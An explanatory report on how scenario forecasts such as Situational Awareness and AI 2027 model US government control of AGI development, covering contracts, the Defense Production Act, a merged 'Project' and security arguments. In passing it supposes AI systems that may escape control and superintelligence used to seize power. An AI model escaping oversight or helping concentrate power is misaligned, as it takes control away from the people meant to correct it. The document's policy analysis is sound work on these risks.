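# How scenario forecasts model US government takeover or direction of AGI development

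## What scenario forecasts are and what forms government control can take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Private companies are trying to build it, and the US government has intervened little so far. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, strategic technologies in which the state was heavily involved.

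Several writers expect the US government to end its hands-off approach to AGI development. Since 2024 they have published scenario forecasts, which are dated, step-by-step stories that they present as a plausible or most likely course of events. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the government runs the final stage of AGI development itself. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, it supervises the leading company through contracts and a committee. In some other accounts, the government gradually adds controls on companies that stay private. Others treat the extent of its role as still undecided.

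### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness, and the forecast dates vary with them. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the term for AI that is competitive with humans in every cognitive domain. This is stricter than "nearly all cognitive work", since a single weakness could keep a system from qualifying. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

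How long the gap between AGI and superintelligence would last depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid speed-up of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. *AI 2027* expresses the speed-up as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. If the cost of training a model of given ability would halve every year without AI, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days until progress reached hard limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, the AI systems would reach them after 18 to 37 days. Most of the change could therefore happen between one annual government budget and the next.

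A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main physical input is compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because compute sits in large buildings and uses a lot of electricity, officials can find it, count it and, with the right legal powers, redirect it.

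Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to secure. Anyone who copies them has the model, and even a very large system's weights fit in a file of a few terabytes. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US military, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. That gives the US government a reason to get involved even if it doesn't want to run an AI company.

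### Forecasts, conditional analyses and recommendations

A scenario in which the US government takes over AGI development may be a prediction, a hypothetical or a recommendation, and different evidence counts against each.

*AI 2027* is a prediction. It says that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its aim is accuracy. It was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. It drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies to see how a crisis might unfold. Its second ending is not purely a forecast, because it was also meant to show a more hopeful outcome. That ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good result from a bad starting position. What the government does in it is better evidence of what *AI 2027* considers workable than of what it expects.

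Hastings-Woodhouse offers a conditional analysis of which safeguards would reduce the danger if the state centralised AGI development. These include a board with binding authority and agreed thresholds at which work must stop. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable. Proof that the US government will never centralise development would make the analysis less useful but would not refute it. To do that, a critic would have to show that the safeguards would fail.

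A recommendation told as a story describes what its author wants people to do. Readers can judge it by whether that course of action would work and whether anyone in power could be persuaded to follow it. These tests apply more to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which treats the government's role as a choice, than to *AI 2027*.

Forecasts and recommendations can overlap. *AI 2027* says in its notes that people sometimes mix the two in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but denies doing so, and Kokotajlo and Lifland hope their story does not come true. Whatever a forecaster intends, a confident prediction that Washington will launch a crash programme may make officials more willing to launch one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

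### Reading the dates and the odds

The title of *AI 2027* has misled some readers about its authors' views. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (their mode). Their medians, the years by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

These numbers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later decades. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. But the cumulative probability rises from 20% to 35% to 45% to 53%, passing one half in 2030, which is therefore the median. The median is later than the mode because AGI can arrive only a little before 2027 but could arrive decades after it. A scenario set in the modal year therefore shows the government acting earlier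 than a scenario set in the median year would.

Detail also lowers the odds. Take a story with three steps. AI systems come to do most AI research by a certain year. The White House then concludes that private companies cannot be left in charge. It then merges the leading labs into one project. Say that each step has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

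0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. Every step is more likely than not, and the story as a whole probably will not happen. A fourth step at 70% brings it down to 24%. Ten steps at 90% each, which would be remarkable confidence about politics, come to 35%.

Critics can misuse this arithmetic in two ways. One is to multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A merger of the labs might seem 10% likely today but 70% likely if the White House had already lost faith in the companies. Multiplying the 10% by the chances of the earlier steps counts the doubt about those steps twice. The other mistake is to treat the probability of a scenario as the probability of its outcome. If the three-step route has a 34% chance, and there is a 20% chance of reaching a merged project another way if that route fails, the merged project has a chance of about 47%.

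Some details in scenario forecasts are illustrative rather than serious claims. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department pays the fictional lab OpenBrain through a particular kind of flexible contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in a note that they are "not at all confident" in this choice and made it to be concrete. The rest of the story could stay the same if the Pentagon used another kind of contract.

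### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

"Government control" covers arrangements that have little in common. The list below starts with the one that leaves a company freest.

1. **Briefings and voluntary testing.** Companies tell officials what they are building and let a government agency try out their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI entered into research and testing agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as R&D World reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had made some reporting compulsory: a company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to notify the government and disclose the results of its safety tests. The order never obliged anyone to run a specific test, and it lasted only until January 2025.

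2. **Procurement contracts.** The government becomes a customer, with a large customer's influence. The conditions can bind the buyer too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out a 2026 deal for the use of its models in classified settings, under which the department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) accepts a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans.

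3. **Security conditions.** Officials decide how a lab must guard its weights and vet its staff. RAND grades such protection on a scale of five levels. A typical fast-growing technology company, in *AI 2027*'s account, reaches the second, and only the top two offer a defence against nation states.

4. **Licensing.** A lab may not train or release a model above some threshold until the government gives permission. Under the 2023 order it only had to give notice.

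5. **A joint management committee.** Officials and company executives decide together what to train, who may have access and what to release. The company keeps its owners and its staff. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is of this type.

6. **Forced transfer of resources.** The government orders that compute or other inputs go to a project it favours, whether or not the companies that were counting on them agree.

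7. **Merger into one project.** The researchers, compute and weights of several labs come under a single direction. Hastings-Woodhouse places a single project under direct government control at the extreme end of the spectrum. Shareholders might still own the companies on paper.

8. **State ownership.** The state takes title to a company or its assets. This is nationalization in the strict sense.

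The order roughly follows how much of the power to decide what gets built passes from company to state, but there are exceptions. A security regime that decides which employees may access a model could constrain a lab more than a committee that meets once a month, and a government that owns a tenth of a lab's shares controls less than one that licenses every training run. Governments can also skip forms or combine them. Writers use the term "soft nationalization" for extensive state control over companies that remain privately owned, which in practice would mean combining several of these measures.

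### Two legal instruments

Two pieces of US law come up repeatedly in these scenarios, one that lets the government make unusual agreements with companies and another that lets it give them orders.

The flexible contract in *AI 2027* relies on Other Transaction Authority, which allows the Defense Department to sign binding agreements that are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms. This suits technology companies that worry about their intellectual property or have never kept accounts in the form the government normally requires. The drawback is weaker oversight, including of what contractors charge.

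The department can use these agreements for research, for prototypes worth up to $500 million and for follow-on production worth up to $100 million. Above those limits, its leaders must determine in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives, and must inform Congress. A company that wins a prototype agreement in open competition and completes it can go on to production without competing again. Obligations under these agreements for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

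OpenAI signed an other transaction agreement (OTA) with the Department of Defense in June 2025 to build prototypes for military and administrative uses. OpenAI says the agreement is worth up to $200 million, but the department committed only $1.9 million at the outset, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. On its own, such a contract is a weak form of control because the company has to agree to it. But the terms are negotiable, so the parties could in principle add security conditions or a role for officials.

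The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defense, in some cases without companies' agreement. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes three sets of powers now in force. Title I allows the president to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III allows the government to use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII allows voluntary agreements between the government and industry, and a reserve of business executives whom the president can call into government service.

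Presidents have used the Act widely, including for ordinary goods. They have used it to prioritize vaccine contracts and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, deliveries of baby formula. In June 2026, President Trump invoked the voluntary-agreement power because of constraints in munitions production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). In October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

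Under the coercive part of the Act, the president might order a lab to accept a contract for a government AGI project, then use the Act's power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to send scarce chips and data-center capacity to that project. Rival labs would keep their owners but could no longer get the compute for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that this could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project, with much the same result as nationalization, though lawyers dispute whether it would be feasible without Congress or the courts. The Act's original text also included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

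Most of the Act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's stopgap bill, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved its expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and the president signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A scenario that relies on these powers therefore assumes that Congress keeps renewing them.

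### Four questions for comparing the scenarios

The scenarios can be compared by asking four questions. What event or realisation triggers government intervention? When does the government act, and is that date the author's most likely year or a median? What form does its control take, on the scale from briefings to ownership? How plausible do informed critics find each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened?

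## The merged government project in Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, the essay series Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, forecasts that the leading American labs will merge into one effort under the government's direction before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls this effort The Project and describes it in the chapter *IV. The Project*. His view of AGI was then a minority one in the AI industry, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

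### The author and the kind of claim

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Before that he did research on economic growth at Oxford and Columbia, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

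Aschenbrenner has money at stake. Roytburg reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) that his fund grew to $45 billion, shrank to about $10 billion in July 2026 and kept a stake in Anthropic. He has since explored plans to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. This financial interest is a reason for caution about his claims on the pace of AI, since AI stocks tend to rise when investors expect fast progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt his claims about the government, because a state takeover could easily hurt the owners of AI companies.

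Aschenbrenner thinks the development of superintelligence will end up in the hands of the national security state. He calls this, his main claim, "not normative, but descriptive". In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he presents the series as the "single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade, which makes it a forecast of the mode, like *AI 2027*. He also says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

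Aschenbrenner also argues at length that The Project is the only sane option, and The New Atlantis describes him as both calling for it and expecting it. He says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in technology, but that working at an AI lab changed his mind about AGI. He expects the same considerations to persuade officials. But even a good argument that only the government can protect AGI supports his forecast only if people in Washington believe it early enough to act.

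### What brings the government in

Situational Awareness starts with the growth of AI capabilities. According to a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the compute behind leading models grows roughly 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms contribute a similar factor. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about tenfold a year, or ten thousandfold over four years. Aschenbrenner adds a further gain from "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to use a computer and carry out long tasks. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of this size would bring AGI by 2027.

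Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research. Algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude a year adds up to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. Aschenbrenner expects these AGIs to achieve that gain in a year or less.

Few politicians will act on a trend line, so Situational Awareness bases its forecast of government involvement on events that make the trend hard to ignore. Its precedent is 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 turned AGI from a fringe topic into a subject for Senate hearings and international summits. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple more years like that would be enough to make the government act. He expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and to outdo people with PhDs at solving problems. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office jobs on a wide scale.

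As these predictions come true, leading scientists, then executives and officials, come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow soon after. Frightening demonstrations speed this up, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The Chinese Communist Party also notices and launches a large AGI effort.

In the scenario, someone then discovers that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American labs, which Aschenbrenner thinks is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". Senators and security officials would react more strongly to a spy scandal than to a benchmark score, whose meaning can be disputed. The scandal would also suggest a specific remedy, because the government already protects secrets from foreign states.

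These triggers don't all have to occur. Suppose a frightening demonstration and a spy scandal each had a 50% chance of moving Washington by 2028. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

This makes the forecast more robust than one in which each step depends on the last. But the two are not really independent, because both matter to Washington only if AI keeps improving quickly. Aschenbrenner concedes that progress might stall, for instance because developers run out of internet text to train on.

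### The dates

*Situational Awareness* attaches dates to each stage, mostly as ranges.

| Period | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | The next shocking jumps in AI capabilities |
| 2026/27 | Washington turns sombre and asks whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |
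| Early 2030s | The whole existing US arsenal is probably obsolete |

The date ranges in Situational Awareness leave the government between zero and about three years from the start of The Project to the intelligence explosion. If The Project started in late 2026 and the explosion came at the end of 2029, officials could build secure data centers and get a merged organisation working beforehand. If both came in 2028, they would have to do this work during the explosion.

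Aschenbrenner's timeline implies that The Project, even if it starts early, will come too late to protect some of the secrets it is meant to secure. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier chapter of the series, he warned that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Counting from June 2024, that means by June 2026, before The Project exists. The Project could still protect the model weights and later discoveries, but he thinks weight security also takes years to prepare.

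In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, but treated these findings as provisional because some deadlines ran to 2028 or later.

### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects the government, the AI labs and the big cloud computing companies to set up a joint venture through defense contracts or something similar. The companies would keep their shareholders, but the venture would function as a project of the national security state. The Defense Department might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to the government's requirements. Aschenbrenner expects this "more suave orchestration" rather than soldiers marching into the labs. He doesn't necessarily expect legal nationalization, though he does not rule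 it out.

Aschenbrenner writes that the labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge, putting the word in quotation marks. His precedent is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released the same day as the essays, he said that companies might contract with the government, or that the government might take the blunter approach of using the Defense Production Act to direct all their compute to The Project.

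Congress would have to take part, both to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power and to provide checks and balances. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. He doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about during the Second World War.

Situational Awareness describes a project in which a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. They would work in rooms built for handling secrets, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The government would help build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost around $500 million and drew about 10 megawatts. He expected the largest cluster to need 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than 20% of US electricity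 production. He said private companies could perhaps pay for it but would struggle, and would need the government's help to build it fast.

The United States would lead a coalition of democracies. At home, the government would keep military uses of superintelligence, while private companies would eventually sell civilian applications, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner notes that this arrangement would be unusually private for something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one.

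The Project combines procurement contracts, strict security conditions and a merger, which puts it just short of state ownership on the scale that begins with briefings. The difference might be small in practice, because a company whose researchers, chips and weights all serve one government customer has little left to decide, whoever owns its shares.

### Heavy involvement and a merger are different claims

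Aschenbrenner moves between a weaker forecast, that the US government will be heavily involved in building superintelligence, and a stronger one, that the leading labs will merge into one project.

The chapter makes both a strong claim, that the leading labs will merge, and a weaker one, that there will be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. When Patel questioned him, Aschenbrenner retreated partway to the weaker claim. He said that intelligence agencies would, at the very least, have to run the labs' security. He also said that the government would be heavily involved even if the labs stayed private, and that the debate was about what form its involvement would take.

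Patel preferred an arrangement in which several companies keep competing, the government helps with security, and a lab has to talk to the president's national security adviser before starting its next big training run. This arrangement would satisfy the weak claim but falsify the strong one. A check of the forecast in 2028 would therefore need to establish whether the labs still compete, because the presence of many officials in their offices would not be enough to show that The Project had arrived.

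Patel also said that policy people in Washington first told him procedural constraints make it very hard to nationalize anything. When he asked whether this would hold for superintelligence, they said they guessed that would be nationalized. Aschenbrenner called this a short summary of his own view. An offhand answer about a technology that did not exist is thin evidence, and the legal obstacles to a merger are considerable. But the answer suggests that some officials resist a takeover because they don't expect superintelligence.

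### Four arguments that the state is necessary

Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot be left to build superintelligence alone, mainly for reasons of security, chain of command, safety and international stability. These reasons support the weak claim much better than the strong one.

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone would make The Project necessary. In *Lock Down the Labs* he distinguishes between model weights and algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries needed to build the model. He estimates that stealing the secrets could help China as much as having a cluster ten or more times larger. Yet in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A lab needs level 4 to have even a chance against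 a determined effort by the most capable states.

AI companies could fix some of their security problems themselves. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away their whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But AI labs have a commercial reason not to follow them, because a lab whose security measures slow its research by 10% falls behind its rivals, even if the country would benefit from every lab accepting the same delay.

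He argues that even good private security would fail against the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. In his view, only the government can subject staff to intensive vetting, threaten them with prison for leaks and defend data centers like military bases. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights even after a crash programme by the companies, if that were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability of theft into single digits would require "more or less, a government project".

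This is a strong argument for government control of security but a weak one for a merger, because the government could vet the staff and guard the data centers of three separate companies. Merging them would save effort by leaving fewer people and sites to protect, but it is hardly essential. The expert's phrase "a government project" doesn't settle the matter either, because it could mean one merged lab or several labs working under military security.

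The chain-of-command argument starts from the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controls it. Aschenbrenner thinks the chief executive of a private lab could plausibly overthrow the US government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He compares leaving superintelligence under a private chief executive's control to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for more than two centuries, whereas he says the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.

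Patel objected that a president with superintelligence could stage a coup too, an objection that later critics have taken much further. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, he has shown only that elected officials must have the final say over how anyone uses superintelligence, which doesn't require a single developer. The US military, for example, commands aircraft from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which remain separate companies.

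A merger has more to offer on safety. Competing labs may rush through the intelligence explosion because any lab that stops to check its systems could lose to one that does not. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use some of its lead over China to solve safety problems, and separate labs can do this only if they coordinate. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when they have ambiguous signs that the next system may escape control and new intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He thinks such decisions would come up week after week, and that ordinary regulation, which takes years of evaluations and standard-setting, could not handle them.

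The management of a merged project could decide to wait without fearing an American rival, as could a government committee with the power to stop every lab at once. So the safety argument supports a merger only if events move too fast for officials to coordinate several companies. Patel said Aschenbrenner might have a point if superintelligence arrived a year after AGI, but he strongly preferred private labs if it took longer.

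The argument from international stability comes closest to requiring a merger. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in the race. In the Patel interview, he draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years gave the Western coalition a kill ratio of 100 to 1. If superintelligence packs a century of progress into less than a decade, a lead of a couple of years could give as large an advantage. It would also leave time for safety work, which a lead of one or two months would not.

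To build such a lead, Aschenbrenner wants to bring together the best Western scientists and use every available chip. He also wants the government to protect data centers from sabotage and attack, and to stop states such as Russia and North Korea from turning superintelligence into weapons. A government could do most of this defensive work with several labs, but pooling the scientists and chips points to a single project.

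Patel doubted that pooling would help, because the labs have different teams, infrastructure and training methods, and someone would have to choose between them in the middle of a race. Aschenbrenner answered that Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, was messy but worked. Patel pointed out that both already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage. The Defense Production Act might let the government concentrate compute in one lab without a merger. So even the best of the four arguments is a stronger case for concentrating resources than for merging companies.

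### Covid and the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner uses two precedents to show that a government can ignore a danger for a long time and then respond on an enormous scale.

One is his experience of Covid. In late February 2020 he thought it was clear that the disease would sweep the country, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. He bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He told Patel that he had foreseen the epidemic but badly underestimated society's reaction to it. He thinks people in AI are now making the same mistake, because they can see the technology coming but forget that the government will respond.

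The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, interprets the same episode differently. He writes that the government acted well after it was too late, and only after people had begun shutting down events on their own. If it were similarly late to respond to AGI, it might find that it was no longer in charge. He also thinks it entirely plausible that Washington, Beijing or both would never wake up to AGI.

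The Covid response shows that Congress can spend trillions very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the state can run a difficult research project, because much of it consisted of payments and restrictions. The closest parallel is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid companies to develop vaccines and promised to buy them. Aschenbrenner says The Project will look more like Warp Speed than like the Manhattan Project. But Warp Speed supported several drug companies that remained rivals, so it is a precedent for heavy government involvement and counts somewhat against a merger.

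The other precedent is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but other scientists dismissed or mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The government then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months to receive $6,000 (about $135,000 today) for his research. Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year.

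By March 1941 the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner argues that the US government acted once most of the relevant scientists agreed, but did so late and clumsily, and he expects the same of The Project.

The Manhattan Project's delays are a useful check on his dates. The full effort began about nine months after the British conclusion and more than two years after Einstein's letter. If Washington's sombre mood in early 2027 corresponds to the British conclusion, The Project could start around the end of that year, as he predicts. If it corresponds only to Einstein's letter, the two-year delay would put the start in 2029, when he expects the intelligence explosion to be under way.

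The analogy has two larger weaknesses. First, much of the world was already at war in 1941, and the United States joined in the month the full effort to build the bomb began. The Manhattan Project is therefore not evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that AGI would compel the government to act even without a major war. Second, the government didn't have to merge existing companies to build the bomb, because nobody was developing one commercially. To create The Project, it would have to combine some of the most valuable private businesses in the country, which have customers, shareholders and rival products.

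One episode suggests that secrecy can begin before the state takes over. In the autumn of 1940, Fermi found that graphite might work in a reactor, and Szilard's appeals eventually kept him from publishing the result. Walther Bothe, a German physicist, then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work, so the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. He tells the story in *Lock Down the Labs* to show how much one secret can matter. But Fermi kept this secret because colleagues pressed him to, a year before the full government effort began.

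### What Aschenbrenner leaves open

Aschenbrenner treats The Project as certain to happen but is unsure when. Officials might understand what is happening a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, or only once it has started. He would prefer the earlier date because it would give the government time to improve security, brief key officials and get a merged lab working. However, he told Patel that he expects officials to understand late, as they did with Covid.

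Patel said that nationalization is irreversible, so it makes sense to find out first how fast AI is really advancing. Aschenbrenner agreed that nobody should nationalize the labs tomorrow. They disagreed about whether it is worse to risk concentrating power for no reason by acting too early or to risk acting only after the weights are already in China.

The choice of allies is also open, and Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of them. The inner circle would develop superintelligence together, and he suggests Britain (where DeepMind is based), Japan and South Korea (for their part in the chip supply chain), and other close democratic allies. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons and not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. These allies would contribute resources and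 act as a check on how the United States used its power.

The outer circle would include many more countries, including non-democracies. They would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and get a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on dangerous uses. This arrangement follows Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries, and the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how much of the coalition would have to be in place before The Project began.

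Aschenbrenner thinks the most important unknown may be whether the government would run the project well. He doesn't say who would choose the research direction, how the checks and balances would work, or what would happen if officials and scientists disagreed about whether to stop. When Patel asked what the owners of superintelligence and robot factories would need from everyone else once the danger had passed, he said he didn't know and that it would "be rough."

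## Control by contract, committee and emergency powers in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner expects the government to start combining the leading labs before the intelligence explosion or as it begins. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the explosion is well under way before officials have any say in how the leading company runs its research. They gain control in small steps, mostly by adding terms to a contract, and they combine the labs in only one of the story's two endings.

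### How the authors arrived at the story

AI 2027 says that its roughly 25 tabletop exercises forced participants to be much more concrete than people usually are about AI, presumably because somebody playing the president has to decide what to do next. Such exercises can show what informed people would do in an official's position, but a real president, with other crises to handle and different advisers, might act differently.

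Most of the government's moves also fall in the less reliable part of the forecast, which starts in 2027. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI systems do more and more of the research, so past trends are a poorer guide. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

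In AI 2027, eight months pass between the first big government briefing, in February 2027, and the creation of a joint management committee in October. If events moved at a fifth of that speed, the gap would be 40 months, and the committee would first meet in mid-2030, under whoever won the 2028 election. At five times the speed, officials would have about seven weeks.

The main actors are two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The other American labs are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain numbers its models, from Agent-0 in late 2025 to Agent-4 in September 2027.

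### A contract, a memo and a theft

In late 2026 the Defense Department hires OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract is public, though OpenBrain does not draw attention to it, and slow military procurement delays its use. AI 2027 guesses that the department would use an other transaction agreement and give it a DX rating, the highest priority for a US defense order.

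In the original text of *AI 2027*, the department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain at this point. The website now describes the department as scaling up such contracts, which fits better with the real agreement OpenAI signed in June 2025. The type of contract matters because the government later gets its place in the company's management by amending it.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and it decides to keep the model in-house. According to a note to *AI 2027*, only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, with several Chinese spies among them. The officials all belong to the executive branch: 15 work at the White House, 10 at the Defense Department, 10 at the Department of Energy, 10 at the federal cybersecurity agency and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

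In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The company is open with them because the executive branch is basically the only body that could still stop it, and officials might find out about the model anyway. The White House can also do OpenBrain favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws or even slowing its competitors.

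AI 2027 leaves Congress and the courts out of this calculation because it treats them as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. Much of the story depends on this assumption. It is easier to accept for Congress than for the courts, since a judge can sometimes block a government action within days if somebody sues, though nobody sues in the story.

In AI 2027, government officials are most interested in cyberwarfare. OpenBrain's Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever the current crisis is. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo with the president's options, from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders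 who say that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

No legal obstacle comes up in this scene. The decision depends on the president's advisers, and a president with different advisers might read the same memo and choose differently.

The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2's weights. The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. The United States and China both reposition military forces around Taiwan.

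Aschenbrenner thought a Chinese spy scandal could well help bring about The Project. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the main change at the company is who guards it. The outcomes may differ partly because Aschenbrenner's scandal alarms senators, whereas in *AI 2027* the company tells the White House and the story mentions no reaction from Congress. *AI 2027* also seems to assume that a government worried about theft will tighten security before it considers taking over the research. This is plausible, since guards are easier to supply than research managers.

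### Tighter security, but no say over research

In May 2027 the president and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it implies, so they keep improving security. OpenBrain's weights are now fairly safe. Its algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because employees can pass many of them on in conversation and still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies.

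The contract now requires anyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their jobs or are sidelined, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. The secrecy rule thus removes some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous model, although no official has given an order about research. The trailing American labs have to adopt some of the same measures.

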